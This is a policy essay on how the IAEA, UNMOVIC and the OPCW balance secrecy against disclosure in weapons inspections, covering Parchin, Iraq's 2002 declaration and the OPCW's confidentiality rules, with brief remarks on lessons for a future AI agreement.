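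One attachment was a table comparing six possible payloads for the missile, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The agency had prepared the analysis with experts from states that had not supplied the information, a good safeguard against governments assessing their own evidence. The agency and these experts concluded that only a nuclear payload fitted. The secretariat had shown the table to member states in February 2008, but the public did not see it until nearly four years later, and nothing in it obviously justified the delay.

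France and Israel had pressed for this kind of disclosure in 2009. According to Hibbs, Russia "cried foul" when Amano suggested that Iran had done weapons work, partly because his case relied on intelligence from member states. Iran published its own explanatory note through the agency in December 2011 (IAEA, 2011).

Independent experts mostly took the evidence seriously but disagreed about parts of it. Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thought there was plenty of evidence of weapons-related work since the late 1980s, some of it suggesting that the work had continued until recently. Heinonen, who had left the agency by then, wrote that the evidence in one of its reports on Iran was detailed but that gaps remained in the agency's knowledge. The most persistent public dispute was over the Parchin chamber. An article in Truthout, *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear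 Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims*, still rejected the agency's claim about it after the final report in December 2015. Publishing the evidence allowed critics to challenge a specific claim but didn't produce agreement.

### Who took the samples at Parchin

Iran let inspectors into Parchin twice in 2005, but they found nothing relevant. They had chosen the areas to visit from satellite pictures available at the time, and none contained the building that the agency later believed held the chamber. By the time the agency knew where to look, Iran was refusing access. Extensive work at the site from early 2012 reduced the agency's chances of finding anything.

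In July 2015, as Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a "Road-map" for settling the questions raised in the 2011 annex. The agency published it, but the text only mentioned a separate arrangement on Parchin and did not give its terms. When American senators asked about the arrangement in August, Amano told them he was legally obliged to keep safeguards information confidential, according to *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators* (2015).

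On 19 August the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iran would use its own experts at the site. The AP was not allowed to keep a copy of the draft, but it transcribed the full text and published it as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). Under the draft, Iran would give the IAEA photographs, videos and environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. Seven samples would come from inside the building, and others from two points outside the complex. The IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of this work, and Amano would then visit as a guest of the Iranian government. Two anonymous officials told the AP that the final text did not differ from the draft.

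Critics in the US Congress called this self-inspection. The Wisconsin Project, in *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran*, worried about its effect on later inspections. Amano replied that he was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had handed inspections to Iran. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, he called the arrangements technically sound but said he could not publish them because he had to keep them confidential, as he did hundreds of arrangements with other states. The White House (2015) also denied any self-inspection and said it had fully briefed Congress in classified settings.

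The agency gave a much better defence on 21 September, after Iran had collected the samples. In *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, Varjoranta (2015) divided the sampling process into twelve elements, including the choice of sampling points, tests of equipment, risk assessment, peer review, continuous surveillance of the swipe sampling, an unbroken chain of custody and laboratory analysis. Iranians had taken part in only one. He said the agency had cooperated similarly with more than 40 states.

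This answers the crudest version of the charge, because it matters less who takes the swab if inspectors choose the spot, watch on camera, seal the sample and analyse it themselves. The comparison with 40 other states is less convincing, because most of them were presumably not suspected of building a bomb. Heinonen said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had taken its own environmental samples, according to *UN agency*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times (2015). Diplomats said Iran had insisted on the compromise as a condition for any investigation of the site.

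Outsiders could not establish whether agency inspectors were present when the samples were taken at Parchin. Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* reported that Western diplomats had said agency experts would be there to oversee the Iranian technicians. The Financial Tribune reported that Iran's atomic energy spokesman said none were present and that Amano declined to say. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote in *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* that inspectors had directed the sampling without being physically there. It was also unclear whose equipment was used. The leaked draft referred to "Iran's authenticated equipment" along with the agency's containers and seals, whereas Varjoranta spoke of the agency's own sampling kits. The final text might have explained the difference, but the agency could not release it.

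Confidentiality also delayed the agency's defence until it was of little use. Congress's period for reviewing the nuclear deal ended the week before Varjoranta spoke, so legislators had relied on a leaked draft and a general assurance from Amano when they argued about Parchin. Varjoranta could probably have listed most of his twelve elements in August without revealing anything specific to Iran, because they describe how the agency takes samples in any country.

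The duty of confidentiality still mattered, because if Amano had published the arrangement at the senators' demand, other governments would have had reason to doubt that their own arrangements were safe. But the duty worked unevenly, since Iran could announce that no inspectors had been present while the agency felt unable to confirm or deny it. A short public description, agreed with Iran alongside the arrangement, would have avoided much of the trouble. It could have covered who would take the samples, who would watch and who would analyse them, without revealing anything about the military site.

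### Evidence that the accused may not see

Iran complained from the beginning that it was being asked to answer other countries' intelligence. The agency showed Iran some of the alleged studies documentation between February and May 2008. In a 117-page reply, Iran confirmed some names, places and organisations but dismissed the documents as forgeries. It pointed to faults in their form and format, and argued that electronic files would have been easy to fabricate or alter. The agency answered in the 2011 annex that the files were too extensive and complex for forgery to be likely.

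An accused state needs to know where a file came from, who handled it and what forensic tests found. The agency had asked the supplier these questions, but the annex did not give the answers. Iran also had not seen the whole case when it replied. In May 2008 the agency could not yet show a link between the uranium project and the warhead project, and it saw documents with evidence of that link only later. Without the link, it would have been much easier to give an innocent explanation for each project.

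The supplier could have equally serious reasons for caution. Intelligence officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had passed the files to his wife shortly before his arrest, and that she had smuggled them out. The officials assumed that he was dead. According to Hibbs, governments also degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes the pictures harder for the agency to authenticate.

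An innocent government might not be able to disprove a document it had never seen, but it could show inspectors the building where the work had supposedly taken place. According to the agency, Iran refused access to workshops named in the files and stopped engaging in any substantive way in August 2008. In the May 2008 meetings, Iran had accepted that the information on the missile payload, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The dispute was therefore over whether the documents were authentic.

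Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that treaty organisations need help from national intelligence agencies. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and check the allegation. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both, but thinks it is critical to effective verification and should become more common. The inspections at Parchin support his argument. In 2005 inspectors had access but poor information, and they went to the wrong places. They reached the right building ten years later, after it had been disturbed.

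Hibbs also thinks the agency needs outside information, but he is more worried about the damage from handling it badly. In late 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph to the Associated Press that appeared to show calculations of a bomb's explosive yield. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. Amano refused to confirm or deny this, and Hibbs thought he was right to refuse. But Iran's ambassador used the episode to argue that Western states wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to pry into the security of developing countries. A state that leaks evidence it has given to inspectors can therefore discredit them, even when they have kept it secret.

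Hibbs argues that the IAEA's credibility ultimately depends on the Director General's judgement. In 2003, ElBaradei rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted secret nuclear work, and he was right. Amano accepted the intelligence on Iran and took what Hibbs calls a "calculated risk" by publishing his conclusions. Four years later, the agency reviewed those conclusions in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), after Iran had answered written questions and held technical meetings with agency experts.

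| Subject | IAEA, November 2011 | IAEA, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Information pointed to a structured programme until the end of 2003, and some work might still be going on | A structure suitable for coordinating the work existed before the end of 2003, and later work was not coordinated |
| Secret uranium supply | The files suggested a project to obtain uranium for undisclosed enrichment | The process design was flawed, and the agency found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had later declared |
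| Bomb design from the smuggling network | Iran might have received more advanced information than Libya had | The agency found no activity that it could trace directly to such information |
| Uranium accounts at one laboratory | Inspectors measured 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg declared | The amount was within the uncertainties of accounting and measurement |

Iran confirmed much of what the IAEA had learned about the organisations involved but still denied that they had formed a weapons programme. This counts against the claim that the files were simply forged. But the agency also dropped or weakened several of its earlier concerns, and reported that it had no credible indications of weapons-related activity after 2009. The 2011 report had made clear that the laboratory figures were unresolved, but a reader could easily have taken 19.8 kg of missing uranium as evidence of diversion. Publishing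 preliminary evidence carries that risk, so the agency has to publish corrections as prominently as the original figures.

In January 2018 Israeli agents removed about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from a warehouse in Tehran. In *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), the Washington think tank FDD argues that this archive shows a more advanced programme than the agency had described, with a weapon design and plans for five warheads by 2003. FDD also cites Harvard researchers who concluded that the agency's 2015 assessment was incorrect. American and British intelligence officials said the files were genuine, although the evidence again came from one of Iran's main accusers, and those vouching for it were its allies.

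FDD wants the agency to inspect every site mentioned in the archive and to publish comprehensive reports. It says reporting became much less clear after the 2015 deal, and suspects that the agency's leaders did not want to find anything that might threaten the deal. Goldschmidt (2009), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar complaint about Egypt. He argued that the agency put its credibility at stake by not discussing the case in its annual reports from 2005 onwards, which gave the false impression that it had resolved the matter.

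Goldschmidt's argument is the stronger of the two, because it would require the agency only to say whether a question is still open, which it could do without revealing a source or a design. If FDD is right about the archive, fuller reporting would not have corrected the 2015 assessment, because the agency did not have the missing documents, which Iran held. But it would have given outside experts more of the agency's reasoning to test, and made it harder for Iran or its accusers to say that the Director General had suppressed the evidence for political reasons.

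## Iraq's weapons files: removing bomb-making detail before release

In 2002, inspectors in Iraq had little more than a week to remove proliferation-sensitive information from thousands of pages. The IAEA faced a similar decision about what to withhold in 2011, when it left the modelling results out of its annex on Iran. An editor has to judge whether a passage would help someone build a weapon, and whether readers can still test the conclusion without it. Governments also have to agree on who should do the editing, which was their main disagreement in 2002.

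### The declaration of December 2002

In resolution 1441, the UN Security Council gave Iraq until 8 December 2002 to declare all its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The IAEA was to check the nuclear part. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA, was to check the rest. Iraq handed over its declaration in Baghdad on 7 December.

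Iraq's weapons declaration ran to 11,807 pages in English, Arabic and Russian, according to *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), a declassified paper by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* reports another 352 pages of supplements. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, probably rounded the total of 12,159 to get his figure of 12,200.

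The 15 Security Council members had originally agreed to receive copies of the Iraqi dossier at the same time, after inspectors had removed the sensitive material, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). The United States wanted the full text immediately. A UN official told the Los Angeles Times that ElBaradei had resisted pressure to hand over the nuclear documents because a leak could give other countries a basic guide to building a nuclear bomb.

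Over the weekend Powell telephoned officials in Colombia, which held the Council's presidency. Colombia's ambassador, Alfonso Valdivieso, then decided that the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would get unedited copies. A Colombian diplomat acknowledged that this was a "political decision" that overrode objections from Syria and others, according to Dawn's *US action angers UNSC members*.

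American diplomats collected the Council's copy in New York and sent it to Washington, where officials copied it for the other four permanent members. Britain and France received theirs on Monday 9 December, and Russia and China the next day, IPS reported. The ten elected members waited until 17 December for an edited version.

Experts from the five permanent members advised UNMOVIC and the IAEA on what to cut from Iraq's declaration, Aita reported in *Weapons Inspectors Begin Analysis of Iraqi Weapons Declaration*. The British government told Parliament that the two inspectorates would make the final decision (Hansard, 2002). Blix asked the five for their comments by 13 December. He said he wanted to remove only "cookbooks for proliferation" (UN News, *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready*, 2002).

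Dawn gives the length of the two edited parts. Its figure for Iraq's original nuclear section is higher than the Los Angeles Times figure, so the table shows a range. The original length of the other sections was calculated by subtraction and excludes the supplements.

| Part of the declaration | Pages from Iraq | Pages given to elected members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2,100 to 2,400 | about 2,000 |
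| Chemical, biological and missile | 9,400 to 9,700 | about 3,500 |
| Total | 11,807 | about 5,500 |

A second Dawn story treats 3,500 pages as the whole edited version, but it seems to have overlooked the nuclear part.

The elected members therefore received a little under half of the declaration. The nuclear section lost at most about a sixth of its pages, while the others lost nearly two thirds. The chemical, biological and missile pages that were removed would probably not all have helped a weapon-builder. Blix had promised a working version of "the main part", so UNMOVIC probably left out much supporting material as well as the dangerous passages.

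### What readers could still check

The IAEA described its cuts in *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, its briefing to the Council on 19 December. The agency had removed information on weapons technology, descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology or to produce material for a bomb, and anything that could serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to buying it. It called this editing minimal. Council members could tell from these categories what kind of material was missing, but not whether a particular cut was necessary.

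Some conclusions were still easy to support after the editing. Blix told reporters that Iraq had declared making 8,500 litres of anthrax, while earlier inspectors had calculated that its equipment could have produced about three times as much. Iraq had not provided enough evidence that it had destroyed all its anthrax. Anyone could follow this argument from the quantities, which do not show how to make the agent.

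The nuclear conclusions were harder to check. The IAEA reported that Iraq had supplied no additional documents on the questions left open in earlier reports, particularly on weapons design and centrifuge development. The agency's own editors had been removing text on those subjects. An elected member of the Security Council could see that its copy contained little on bomb design, but had to take the agency's word that Iraq had added nothing new.

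This mattered because the American case against Iraq relied heavily on omissions from the declaration. On 19 December Powell said that its "systematic holes and gaps" did not result from accidents or "editing oversights", according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002). A diplomat who had seen the edited version told Dawn that UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the five permanent members seemed to have made many of its gaps. Powell had access to the full text and could tell Iraq's omissions from the editors' cuts, but the governments he was trying to persuade could not.

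The same diplomat said that the edited copy contained no summary and no statement by Iraq that it had no weapons programme. If so, the editors removed too much, because a denial would not help anyone build a weapon. Blix and ElBaradei partly made up for this by telling the Council what Iraq claimed. They had also read the full text themselves, which gave elected members a view that did not come from Washington.

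Editing took time that inspectors needed for analysis. Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had held the text for a week before the working version was ready, but that preparing that version had kept his analysts fully occupied. His comments were therefore provisional, and some Council members had received their copies only a day earlier.

### Five states and the other ten

Syria returned its edited copy. Its ambassador attended the closed meeting on 19 December but did not take part, arguing that the ten elected members could not evaluate a declaration they had not received in full (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*, 2002). Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had already called the American handling of the document "unfortunate".

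The argument continued in public the next day, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4677th meeting* (2002). Syria's representative asked the Council to correct its "error" and said many members wanted the full declaration so that they could form their own views. Cameroon's representative complained that Council members were often tempted to treat agreement among the five permanent members as agreement among all 15. He cited resolution 1441, which all 15 had voted for before splitting into smaller groups to carry it out. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, replied that it was something of a myth that the five settled matters in advance. He said they had "necessarily" done so on Iraq, but on nothing else that year.

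Greenstock had a reasonable case on the nuclear section. The five permanent members already knew how to build nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids them to help others do so. But this does not explain why they also received the chemical, biological and missile sections uncut, when some elected members might have had experts of their own. The Council also did not consistently divide its members by what they already knew. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and was due to join the Council in January, but Valdivieso said it would get an edited copy like the other new members.

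The American role was the most awkward part of the arrangement, because the government pressing hardest for a finding against Iraq had copied the evidence for the other permanent members and helped choose what the elected members would see. The inspectorates had their own copies from Baghdad, so they could have detected any tampering, and nobody seems to have shown that any occurred. Still, the Council could have avoided much of the suspicion by leaving the copying to UNMOVIC. It could also have let a few experts from elected states read the full chemical and missile sections in UNMOVIC's offices, under the same secrecy rules as the inspectors.

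### The names of the suppliers

The editors also blacked out the names of foreign companies that had sold equipment or materials to Iraq. A list of suppliers can help someone build a weapon, as the IAEA recognised in its third category, but Blix withheld the names mainly because inspectors depended on these companies for information. He told reporters that if he published their names, the inspectors "would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information". Rolf Ekeus, who had led the UN inspections for much of the 1990s, had followed the same policy. His teams asked companies what they had sold and to whom, and used the answers to trace Iraq's front companies.

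Naming the suppliers could also have been unfair, because most of the declared sales were legal when they took place, before 1991. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesman, asked whether a company should be held responsible if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewery. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, Council members worried that Iraq had deliberately named prestigious firms to embarrass their governments. Publishing the names would have spread Iraq's accusations before anyone had checked them.

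But governments were also protecting themselves. American, British and French companies were on the list, so three of the five states advising on the cuts had an interest in this cut. When a British member of Parliament asked his government to publish the names of the British suppliers, a minister replied on 17 December that it would be premature to comment.

The next day, in a story reposted by TomDispatch (2002), The Independent reported that Iraq's uncensored declaration listed 150 foreign companies, including some from the United States, Britain, Germany and France. The elected members had received their blacked-out copies only the evening before. Iraq, the inspectorates and five governments all held the full text, and any of them could have been the source. The diplomat quoted by Dawn said that the edited version also left several West German and Swiss companies legible in the 709-page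 missile section, and that the editors appeared to have worked in a rush. UN inspectors had already accidentally disclosed several suppliers of Iraq's biological programme in a 1999 report.

### The inspectors' history and their archive

UNMOVIC had more time to write its own account. In 2005 its staff began a compendium, or reference history, of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, leaving the nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNMOVIC (2006) published a summary first, on 21 June 2006, because the full text was long and contained information that it could not release. A redacted version of the full text, *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), went online on 27 June 2007 and runs to more than 1,050 pages.

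Two days later Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, explained the redactions to the Council on the day it closed the commission down. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007), his staff had applied two principles. The first was to remove information on technology, research and production that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The second was to remove confidential names, including those of foreign companies, institutions, banks, countries and individuals. The OPCW has since kept chemical structures out of public summaries for a reason similar to the first.

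The first principle withholds little that readers need to judge whether Iraq complied. Without releasing any blueprints, Perricos could say publicly that UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes. He could also say that 326 missile engines remained unaccounted for.

The second principle has a greater drawback, especially where it covers countries. Perricos hoped the compendium would offer lessons for future inspectors, and one obvious lesson concerns export controls. A reader can learn that Iraq bought equipment abroad but not which governments failed to stop the sales. The case for withholding the name of a company that helped the inspectors is much stronger than the case for sparing a government embarrassment.

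The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also found no stockpiles and no sign of revived programmes. Iraq's denial in 2002 had been right on the central point. Perricos told the Council that UNMOVIC had not been able to see the group's supporting documents, its interviews or the details of its site inspections. The UN inspectors could therefore compare the group's conclusions with their own but could not check the evidence for them.

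The inspectors' archive was harder to edit than the compendium. It included paper documents, videotapes and equipment, according to *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007), a briefing by the independent research group Security Council Report. Buchanan told Arms Control Today in July 2007 that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with proliferation-sensitive information. Archivists therefore could not withhold a few boxes and release the rest, and UNMOVIC had only 14 employees left for the work.

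The Council therefore relied mainly on long closure periods. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) records its members' suggestion to restrict access to "confidential" information for 30 years and to "strictly confidential" information for 60. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* states that the Secretary-General would then review the documents every five years. A three-person committee could recommend earlier access in particular cases, but its recommendation would go to the Council, where the five permanent members would again have strong influence.

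A sixty-year closure may end while a weapon design in the files still works, and it may keep the name of a defunct company secret for longer than necessary. The five-yearly reviews address the first problem, and the committee could address the second if asked. Historians can currently read UNMOVIC's account of Iraq's programmes but not most of the records behind it.

### The captured documents website

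While UNMOVIC was still preparing its compendium, the United States published raw Iraqi files with much less care. In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website for documents drawn from some 48,000 boxes that U.S. forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had pressed for the site, hoping the public would find new evidence of the danger Saddam Hussein had posed before the war.

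Officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before posting them, according to Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006). But roughly a dozen of them alarmed nuclear experts, who thought they amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. About two weeks before the shutdown, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained, and officials quickly removed two documents, as Broad reported in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (2006), but left the rest of the site running. On 2 November 2006, after The New York Times asked about the experts' complaints, the office of the Director of National Intelligence suspended public access to the whole site. The director, John Negroponte, had been the American ambassador to the UN when the elected members received their edited copies in 2002.

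The site's purpose made good redaction difficult. UNMOVIC's editors knew what their history was meant to establish, so they could judge whether it needed a particular technical passage. The American reviewers could not make that judgment, because the public was meant to draw the conclusions. The only safe rule then is to withhold anything that might help someone build a weapon, and applying it requires people who can recognise such material in a large and mostly harmless collection.

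An IAEA official told Arms Control Today that the agency's inspectors had raised concerns about the website internally (*Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*). The agency had not yet warned the United States when the newspaper published its story.

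## The chemical weapons treaty's rules for protecting secrets

Unlike the American reviewers of the captured Iraqi files, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, agreed on rules for protecting secrets before their inspectors collected anything. They needed detailed rules because the treaty opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection as well as weapons sites. The OPCW (2025) reports that it carried out 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial sites. The companies that own such plants did not sign the treaty, but their governments have promised to let inspectors in. AI developers would be in a similar position under an international agreement on AI.

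The basic rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), and the *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) fills in the details. Under both, inspectors should ask only for the information they need to check compliance, which limits what the secretariat could leak.

### How the rules work

Secretariat staff may see a confidential document only if their work requires it, and seniority alone does not entitle them to see it. Each job description specifies what kinds of confidential information the holder may see. The secretariat logs every access, and the Director-General makes the final decision on who needs to know what.

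The treaty's confidentiality annex entitles every member government to the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including general reports on the results of verification and each state's declarations. A confidentiality marking determines how governments must handle a document but does not remove their right to this data, so even a declaration with the highest marking can go to all 193 members.

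The OPCW therefore shares a weakness with the IAEA, but it has controlled delivery more tightly. Under the procedure described in OPCW (2008), an accredited representative had to collect confidential papers in person, in front of two members of staff. Each state got only one copy of each paper for a meeting. The secretariat also asked governments not to send it classified material by email, post or courier. A diplomat could still show a paper to a journalist, but probably fewer people had access to it than to documents on the IAEA's GovAtom website.

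Confidential documents carry one of three markings, depending on how much harm their disclosure could do to the treaty, a state or a company.

| Marking | Harm from disclosure | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to their interests | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, agreements on how to inspect a plant, unpublished information about production |
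| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results, site plans, process data, customer lists |

A state chooses the marking for the information it supplies, and it can put its declarations at any of the three levels. If it sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General assigns a provisional marking and consults the state. Staff mark the documents they write, subject to the Director-General's decision. A document that draws on several sources normally gets at least the highest marking among them.

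These markings last indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. An OPCW paper could therefore stay closed even longer than UNMOVIC's most sensitive files. The secretariat can review old markings, but it needs a state's written consent to lower or remove the marking on information the state supplied.

The secretariat stores files on inspected plants under codes, so that someone who opened a file without permission would not immediately know which plant it described. A competitor might still recognise the plant from its process.

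The most sensitive papers may never reach the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, because inspectors can read process diagrams, site plans and customer lists at the plant and leave them locked up there. This is probably the system's best protection for trade secrets. But anyone who later questioned the inspectors' conclusion would have only their account of what the papers showed.

Managed access limits what inspectors see during the visit. The inspected state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the treaty, and can propose ways to protect them. Inspectors must consider these proposals, but the state still has to show that it is complying.

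The treaty's most detailed list of measures for protecting secrets applies to challenge inspections, which a member can request at any site in another member state that it suspects of cheating. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers or ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of chemicals that the treaty lists. This last measure works like an information barrier.

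Inspectors could also carry secrets out by accident, for example in dust on their clothes or residue in an instrument. The policy therefore allows for changes of clothing and extra cleaning of equipment. Inspectors may have to leave detachable parts behind or, if nothing else works, the whole instrument.

Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but their general duty of secrecy under the annex has no end date. The secretariat must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. In performance reviews, managers also consider how well employees have protected confidential information.

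The final set of rules covers release, or disclosure to anyone outside the OPCW and its member governments. The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working, and unclassified information about a particular state if that state agrees. Releasing anything else requires a decision by the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, or by the Conference, which includes all members. Either body can also send confidential material to the UN Security Council and General Assembly without making it public.

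A state accused of a breach might refuse its consent. Under the policy, a state may not use confidentiality to conceal noncompliance, or withhold consent to avoid its obligations. But the policy does not specify who decides whether a refusal is improper. One paragraph requires a decision of the Council or Conference when the state has not agreed to a release, which suggests that they can overrule a refusal. But another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent to the proposed release. The accused state could use this ambiguity to delay publication. Its argument would be weaker than Iran's under Iran's safeguards agreement, which has no similar rule against abusing confidentiality.

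### An inspection of an invented plant

Suppose a company makes a printing-ink solvent that could also be used to make a chemical weapon. The company's most valuable secret is a catalyst used for a different product in the next building. The treaty lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, and the solvent is in Schedule 2. The OPCW carried out 42 inspections of Schedule 2 sites in 2024, and they took an average of 18 inspector-days each.

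The government declares the plant and marks the declaration Protected. It then negotiates a facility agreement with the OPCW, in consultation with the company. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may examine, how they will take and test samples, and where confidential papers will stay.

When the inspectors arrive, their government escorts ask them to stay out of the building with the catalyst. The team leader agrees once the escorts show that no pipe connects the building to the solvent line. In an office at the plant, the inspectors compare the process diagram and production log with the declaration. They check the company's total sales against its customer records without copying any names. A sample from the line contains the solvent and no undeclared scheduled chemicals.

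During the visit, one inspector overhears the catalyst's operating temperature and writes it down. She should not have recorded it, because it has nothing to do with the treaty, and the escorts watch her destroy the page.

Before leaving, the team gives the government its preliminary findings and copies of the material it is taking away. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant to compliance after full consultation, the government may not block it. Anything they gathered but did not list and copy counts as irrelevant, so they must return or destroy it.

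| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The company | It keeps its diagrams, logs and customer records, and learns the result through its government |
| Its government | The preliminary findings and copies of what the inspectors take away |
| The secretariat | The inspection report, marked Protected and filed under a code, and the sample result, marked Highly Protected |
| Other member states | The plant's declaration and general reports on verification, with any details from the inspection in a less sensitive form if necessary |
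| The public | One more inspection in the annual total for Schedule 2 sites |

The copying rule lets the government check what the inspectors have taken. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that an AI agreement should go further and let the inspected side verify what monitors have collected, kept and disclosed. OPCW members can check fairly well what inspectors collect, but they rely mostly on the secretariat's word about what is kept and disclosed.

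The public learns almost nothing from a single addition to an annual total, which does little harm if the plant has broken no rules. But if the sample had contained an undeclared ingredient of a nerve agent, the secretariat would raise this with the government. If the government gave no good answer, the Council could bring the case to the United Nations. Outsiders would then need to know about the sample, how the inspectors had handled it and what the government had said, but not the customer list or the details of the process.

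The policy lets the secretariat prepare for this. Staff can mark each paragraph of a document separately, or put all the confidential material in an annex to an otherwise unclassified text. The whole document still carries the highest marking given to any part of it, but the Council could later release the harmless parts without having the document rewritten. Staff would do well to write every report this way, because they cannot know at the time of an inspection which case will end in a public accusation.

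### After a suspected leak

The Director-General must investigate a breach of confidentiality if a state alleges one or there is enough other evidence to suspect one. He first decides whether there is a case to answer. If there is, and it affects a state's interests, he tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. He can suspend the suspected employee or cut off access to certain information until the investigation ends.

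He then writes two versions of his report. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained. Any member state can ask for the second version, which leaves out the confidential material. He also includes a summary for members in his annual report on confidentiality, so they can learn how he dealt with a leak without the leaked information spreading further.

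An employee who breaks the rules faces disciplinary measures. The Director-General can censure former staff in writing, bar them from future employment at the OPCW or withdraw their financial entitlements. These penalties might not deter someone with a well-paid job offer from a competitor.

A court could impose a heavier penalty, but OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official work. The Director-General may consider waiving immunity only if a particular person was responsible for a serious breach that caused damage. Even then, a national court must have jurisdiction over the case, and the policy leaves governments to ensure that one does.

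If a state is not satisfied with the Director-General's report, it can ask for the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. Iran wanted the IAEA to copy this body. According to the OPCW, the Commission has 20 members who serve in a personal capacity, and it can hear three kinds of dispute:

- disputes over a breach that involves both a state and the OPCW
- disputes that the Conference refers to it
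- disputes that two states agree to bring to it

The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration. So if an inspector sold a state's secrets, the Commission could not order the OPCW to do anything for that state.

The Commission has had little or nothing to do except prepare for disputes. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had yet asked the Commission, then in its nineteenth year, to resolve one. The Commission held a simulated exercise two years later (OPCW, 2018). In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, described plans for another mock case with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and mentioned no real one.

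The absence of disputes is only weak evidence that the OPCW has had no leaks. A company whose process turns up at a competitor may never find out how it got there, and a government that suspects an inspector of leaking may prefer to complain privately.

### What companies and critics can object to

A company has reason to find these remedies inadequate, because it could lose a process worth millions and recover nothing, even if the culprit is dismissed. It cannot take a case to the Commission, so it depends on its government's willingness to complain. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The drafters of the policy considered compensation, but *Expert Group on Confidentiality, Eighth Report* (1995), from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, recorded that no one had made a further proposal and left the matter for more study. The 2017 policy still leaves compensation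 to governments.

Critics of secrecy can object that the system protects too much. The accused state chooses the markings for its own information, and these do not expire automatically. According to the OPCW's 2008 guidance, even unclassified information from a member state does not become public without that state's consent. In 2024 the secretariat introduced a marking for unclassified material too, OPCW OFFICIAL, which Melono presented as a way to handle such material uniformly.

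A state that declares chemical weapons can even have its name kept confidential. According to the OPCW's report on 2024, eight countries have declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in the two main categories. The report names seven of them and calls the other "a State Party", because that government asked for its name to be treated as highly protected information. All the declared stockpiles are gone, so it is hard to see what military or commercial secret the name could still protect.

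On balance, the companies' complaint is more serious than the critics' for routine inspections, but less serious when a government is accused of a breach. Most inspections find nothing that the public needs to know, so a rule that favours the plant's owner does little harm. The rule is much harder to defend when the inspected government is under suspicion and has a say in what others may read.

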